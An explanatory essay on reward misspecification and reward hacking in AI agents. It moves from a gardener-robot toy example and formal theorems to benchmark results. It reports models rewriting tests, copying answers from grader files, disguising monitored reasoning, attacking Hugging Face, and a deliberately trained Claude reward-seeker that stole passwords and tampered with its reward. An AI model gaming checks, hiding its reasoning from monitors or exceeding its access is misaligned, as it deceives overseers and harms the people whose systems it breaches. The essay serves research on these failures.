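Suppose the gardener cares about tidiness, t, and flowers, f. Water, ground and the robot's time are limited, so t + f can be at most 10. Each extra unit of tidiness matters less to her than the last, so the garden is worth 6√t + f to her. The robot's reward is t alone, and t starts at 1.

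| Tidiness (the robot's reward) | Flowers | Worth to the gardener |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 15 |
| 9 | 1 | 19 |
| 25 | −15 | 15 |
| 100 | −90 | −30 |

A negative number for flowers means lasting damage, such as soil packed so hard that nothing grows in it. A robot too weak to raise tidiness above 9 leaves the gardener better off. A stronger robot with the same reward has undone that gain by the time tidiness reaches 25, and beyond that point it leaves her worse off than having no robot.

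The second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can be as large as we like. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and some omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. The second condition matters in the garden example. If the flower bed could never get worse than bare, the robot would stop at a tidiness of 10 and the garden would be worth about 19.0, still well above the starting value.

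The theorem also requires the features to compete, as leaves and flowers do when the flower bed lies on the robot's route. The reward must keep rising with the features it mentions, so it can't be capped. The robot must also get as close as possible to the highest available reward, which many real agents never do. The theorem therefore gives reason to worry about very capable agents with open-ended rewards, but it doesn't show that every incomplete reward leads to a bad outcome.

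Choosing different features to reward doesn't help when the conditions hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that ranks posts for its users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, all of which compete for limited attention. The total value to the designers eventually falls below its starting level, whichever two of the four they reward.

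One remedy is to have the robot keep every omitted feature at its present level, so that any gain in reward is a real gain. But then the robot has to know what the gardener left out. Another is to change the reward as the garden changes. At the start, a little more tidiness is worth three times as much to her as an equal increase in flowers. At a tidiness of 9 the two are worth the same, so she should stop the robot there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this kind of supervision works if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't stop them from changing the reward. The last two conditions seem harder to guarantee with a more capable robot.

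### When is a simpler reward safe?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when an agent can raise one reward without risk of lowering another. They call two reward functions hackable if switching policies can raise the return under the first and lower it under the second.

In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If she rewards only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, even though those two are worth more to her. If she rewards the attic and the bedroom, leaving out only the kitchen, no such reversal is possible as long as the robot either definitely cleans each room or definitely doesn't.

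This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and never cleans any other room. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.5. The first policy scores higher on the reward for the attic and bedroom, 0.6 to 0.5, but the owner prefers the second, 1.5 to 0.6.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can follow any policy, including random ones, two rewards are safe from hacking only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Suppose two rewards never conflict and neither is constant. Some policy is then best on both, and some policy is worst on both. Any other policy can be compared with a random choice between these two. Suppose it scores the same as a 40% chance of the best policy on the first reward, but the same as a 60% chance on the second.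 A 50% chance of the best policy then beats it on the first reward and loses to it on the second, which is a conflict. The two percentages must therefore be equal for every policy, so the rewards rank all policies the same way.

The result still holds if we consider only policies that are close to the best, or almost free of randomness. But if the list of policies is finite, there is always a safe reward that tells some policies apart without ranking them all exactly as the original does. The reward for the attic and bedroom is an example. There isn't always a safe reward that drops some of the original's distinctions without adding new ones.

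Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable if we treat it as a stand-in for everything people value. This means only that a harmful change of policy exists, and training may never come near it. They acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, since it also counts good policies that the agent is very unlikely to discover, such as solving climate change while it learns to wash dishes.

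*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition of reward hacking, which compares an agent with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. The proxy reward has to correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and an agent trained on the proxy is hacking the reward if it earns less true reward than the base policy. If the base policy is the gardener's starting point, a robot that raises tidiness from 9 to 16 isn't yet hacking the reward. It lowers the garden's worth from 19 to 18, but that is still at least as much as the garden was worth at the start. At a tidiness of 36, the robot is hacking the reward because the garden is worth 10, which is less than at the start.

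### Do more capable models cheat more?

Early experiments found the same rise and fall as in the gardener's table. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested nine imperfect rewards, and Skalse and colleagues report that five led to reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large preference model in place of human raters and trained smaller models to imitate it. Optimising answers against a smaller model kept raising that model's score, but the large model's score rose and then fell.

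The evidence on language models is more mixed. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told the models that the instructions took priority over the tests, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one set based on real software projects, but only 2.9% in a set of shorter puzzles. Some models rewrote the tests, and others wrote code that made any comparison come out as equal. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

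*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models longer tasks that they could do honestly. In one, a model had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 looked around the folder, found a file that the grader used, and copied the answers from it in two steps. The table shows how often six of the models completed their tasks and how often they used shortcuts like this.

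| Model | Tasks completed | Cheating, standard tasks | Cheating, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of tasks but cheated at very different rates, so capability alone can't explain the cheating. Training probably explains more. The two DeepSeek models started from the same base model, but R1-Zero was then trained with reinforcement learning, while V3 was trained mainly to imitate examples. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewards, because all of this later training differed. Stricter checks and less access to the grader's files cut the average cheating rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with no significant loss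 in completed tasks.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system. The agents could see tests of each feature, while hidden tests combined the features in ways the instructions required. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden scores, but no model closed it completely. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the program.

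Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap between visible and hidden test results as reward hacking, but some of it is probably honest failure. A weak model that tries and fails to make its features work together will also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. In other cases the agent clearly cheated, such as one that wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. Both kinds of gap are a problem for someone who relies on the visible tests, but only the second shows that a model is gaming them.

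Other measurements also disagree on whether more capable models cheat more often. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of tests by Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. When Anthropic told the models not to cheat, the rates fell to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. But IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four test games in which models exploited loopholes more often as they became more capable.

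*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects further results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on its set of software tasks. The coding company Cursor found that more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Rogero concludes that the evidence on how often models cheat is mixed, but that their methods of cheating have become more sophisticated. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking.

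Comparing the rewards for cheating and for honest attempts helps reconcile these results. Suppose a model earns 1 for passing a task and 0 for failing. It passes in 30% of its honest attempts, always passes when it cheats, and at first cheats in 5% of attempts. Its average reward is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.335. If training compares each attempt's reward with this average, as methods for language models often do, cheating scores 0.665 above it and honest attempts score 0.035 below it on average, so the model learns to cheat more. If the model always passed honestly, both kinds of attempt would earn 1 and training would favour neither.

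Greater capability therefore makes a model more likely to succeed honestly on any given task, but it also gives the model more ways to cheat. Developers also tend to set harder tasks for better models. Thaman's harder tasks required two to ten times as much honest work but left the same shortcuts open, and no model cheated less on them.

Developers can also make cheating harder to detect. According to Rogero, when they base a model's rewards partly on monitoring its written reasoning, the model can learn to disguise that reasoning and keep cheating.

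### Knowing what the gardener means

A more capable agent can also work out what an instruction leaves unsaid, which the theorems don't take into account. A neighbour who agrees to tidy the leaves doesn't need to be told to spare the dahlias or to leave next door's trees alone. A language model can fill in the same gaps because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing. If such a model runs the robot, the gardener can say what she wants in a sentence, and the reward no longer has to express everything she means.

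There is good evidence that plain instructions can reduce cheating. In one set of impossible puzzles, Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose instruction to pass the tests. When they told it to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task, the rate fell to 1%, though o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the same instruction. On the larger software tasks, letting a model hand the problem to a person reduced cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3.

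Not all of a model's habits come from rewards, either. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-related properties seem to come from learning to predict text and then imitating examples, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The researchers caution that this may not hold for other models or future versions of Gemini.

But a model can know what somebody wants without learning to do it. In a METR test that Rogero cites, a model cheated in 80% of attempts with the original instructions, and in 95% when METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. When told "Please do not cheat", it still cheated in 80%. In *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, the journalist Harry Booth describes an experiment in which the interpretability company Goodfire gave models mathematics puzzles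 and a file with the answers, and told them not to open the file. Training rewarded correct answers, and the models learned to look at the file almost every time.

The instruction was clear, but it had no effect on the reward. A correct answer received the same reward whether or not the model had opened the file, so training strengthened whatever behavior produced correct answers most reliably. To counter this, Goodfire detected signs of cheating in the model's internal activity and reduced the reward when they appeared. So far the company has tried this only on models about 1/300 the size of the largest ones.

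The same could happen to the gardener. She might begin with a model that understands her sentence and acts on it, then try to make it faster by training it further on the number of leaves in the basket. After that training, it could still explain exactly what she meant but do something else. So she has a reason to train as little as possible on a crude count.

### Does a trained agent pursue its reward?

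So far we have assumed that a trained agent tries to get as much reward as it can. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this is usually wrong. Reward changes an agent during training by making some decisions more likely in similar situations, but that doesn't mean the agent comes to want reward.

In Turner's example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the decisions that led to it, such as grabbing trash that is in the middle of the robot's view. None of those decisions involved the button. Later the robot becomes clever enough to work out what the button does and could press the button itself. Turner questions whether it would, because pressing the button would make it more inclined to press buttons in future, and a robot that cares about putting trash away can foresee that less trash would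 then end up in the can.

The usual reply is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes with reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't make that their main aim. Some theorems guarantee that a learning program will end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but they assume that the agent tries everything often enough, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself.

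Turner concludes that researchers should stop looking for a reward that is safe to maximise and think of rewards as a schedule for building good habits. If he is right, the theorems about proxies apply less to trained agents than they seem to, because they describe agents that maximise the reward.

In the comments on Turner's post, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objects that once an agent understands the world well, it will tend to earn more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Training should then come to favour reward-seeking, unless the reward matches the task perfectly. Lukas Finnveden adds that small mismatches may be enough. If people rate an agent's answers, the agent can almost always score slightly higher by working out which answer they will rate highest.

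Steve Byrnes replies that a small advantage in reward doesn't determine which policy training produces, since other features of a training method can favour a simpler one. An agent that already cares about the task may also avoid the experiences that would teach it to care about reward. Another commenter thinks an agent that plans ahead is unlikely to do this, because if it can predict how training will change it, it should also be able to predict where the reward is.

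Turner's argument seems logically sound. Training an agent with a reward doesn't show what the agent is after, and the trash robot is a believable example of an agent that is after something else. How often this happens is an empirical question. Turner's argument was about methods that adjust a policy directly from rewards, and Turner had not yet tried to analyse agents that start out as language models, which is the case that now matters most. A language model has been trained on text about graders and rewards before its first task, so thoughts about them are already there for further training to strengthen.

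Some models also reason about training itself. The evaluation company Apollo Research, in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Misaligned!*, says the model GLM-5.3 sometimes considers that a bad action during training could make it more likely to act badly later. This happened in about one or two of every thousand runs. This reasoning resembles the foresight Turner expected of the trash robot, although Apollo worries that a model could use it to protect bad aims as well as good ones.

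### The right reward and the wrong aim

An agent can also learn the wrong aim from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that lives in a small grid and earns a reward for each tree it chops down. Trees grow back faster when more are standing. The designers want as much wood as possible over an endless run, and the reward measures exactly that.

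At first the agent is clumsy and there are always plenty of trees, so every improvement in chopping speed raises its reward, and it learns to chop as fast as it can. Once it is good at this, it fells trees faster than they can regrow, until hardly any are left. It learns to leave enough trees standing only after much more training.

The reward was right from the start, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are ten trees, and one grows back every ten steps if at least five are standing, but only every hundred steps if fewer are. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that chops every tree as soon as it can gets about 20 trees, while one that always leaves five standing gets about 105. The reward therefore strongly favours restraint, but the agent had no reason to learn it early in training.

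This failure differs from cheating, and a better reward wouldn't fix it. The robot that learns to carry leaves to the gate because the basket always stood there has the same problem. The tree-chopper's habit was harmless while the agent was incompetent but became destructive as the agent grew more capable, so here too a reward that had seemed to work stopped working. More varied experience, including some with very few trees, would have helped.

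### When training produces reward-seeking

A different risk is that the agent learns to please its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure it, the researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and the company's leaders prefer honesty. The other set swaps the two preferences. If the copies then behave differently, the difference shows whose preferences the model follows.

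They applied this to versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the job.

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
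| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version might look honest or dishonest in an ordinary test, depending on which behaviour it expected the grader to reward. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless programming style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the model increasingly favoured the grader's preferences as training went on, while its choices between other parties, such as users and company leaders, changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, an open model that had been trained to cheat shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 points for the original model.

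These figures come from unfinished versions of a model, and the size of the trend varied between tasks. The large amount of text about honesty also seems to have made the early version keep more promises, whatever the documents said about the grader. The method also doesn't show whether a model pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. But it shows that training on rewards made beliefs about the grader matter more, which the trash robot example gives no reason to expect.

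Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) deliberately produced a more extreme case in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a large Claude model on 80 sets of tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In simulations, the model then stole passwords and attacked other organisations' computers to get an answer key. The version they started from never made such attacks. The trained model was also willing to tamper with its own reward, which comes close to what Turner thought unlikely.

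The same model seemed well behaved when no grader was visible. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* explains that the model refused to help with a terrorist plot when an ordinary user asked, but the researchers could get it to help by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or to collect reward beyond the task. They warn that ordinary behavioural tests would hardly have revealed the problem.

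The variety of tasks may help explain why training produces models like this. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 rounds of training. With ten kinds of task, the model gets 1,000 rounds to learn the particular skill for each. With 1,000 kinds, it gets only ten. But working out what the grader rewards is useful in every kind of task, so this habit can gain strength in all 10,000 rounds either way. *Physics of RL* studies this idea in a simple mathematical model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking win out even if it is very rare at the start.

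But seeking reward isn't the only habit that helps with every kind of task, so training won't necessarily favor it over the others. A commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic is also useful almost everywhere and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Reading instructions carefully would be another example, and one that developers would want to spread.

Variety is the gardener's standard fix for an agent that has learned to chop too fast or to carry leaves to the gate, but it may encourage an agent to study its grader. A more accurate reward doesn't fully solve that problem. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that pursues its developers' goals and one that pursues a good grade behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right behaviour. Telling them apart requires a case where the two goals conflict, and a capable model may recognise such a case as a test. When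 the researchers stated a conflict between the grader and the user directly in the instructions, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and wrote its code the way the user wanted.
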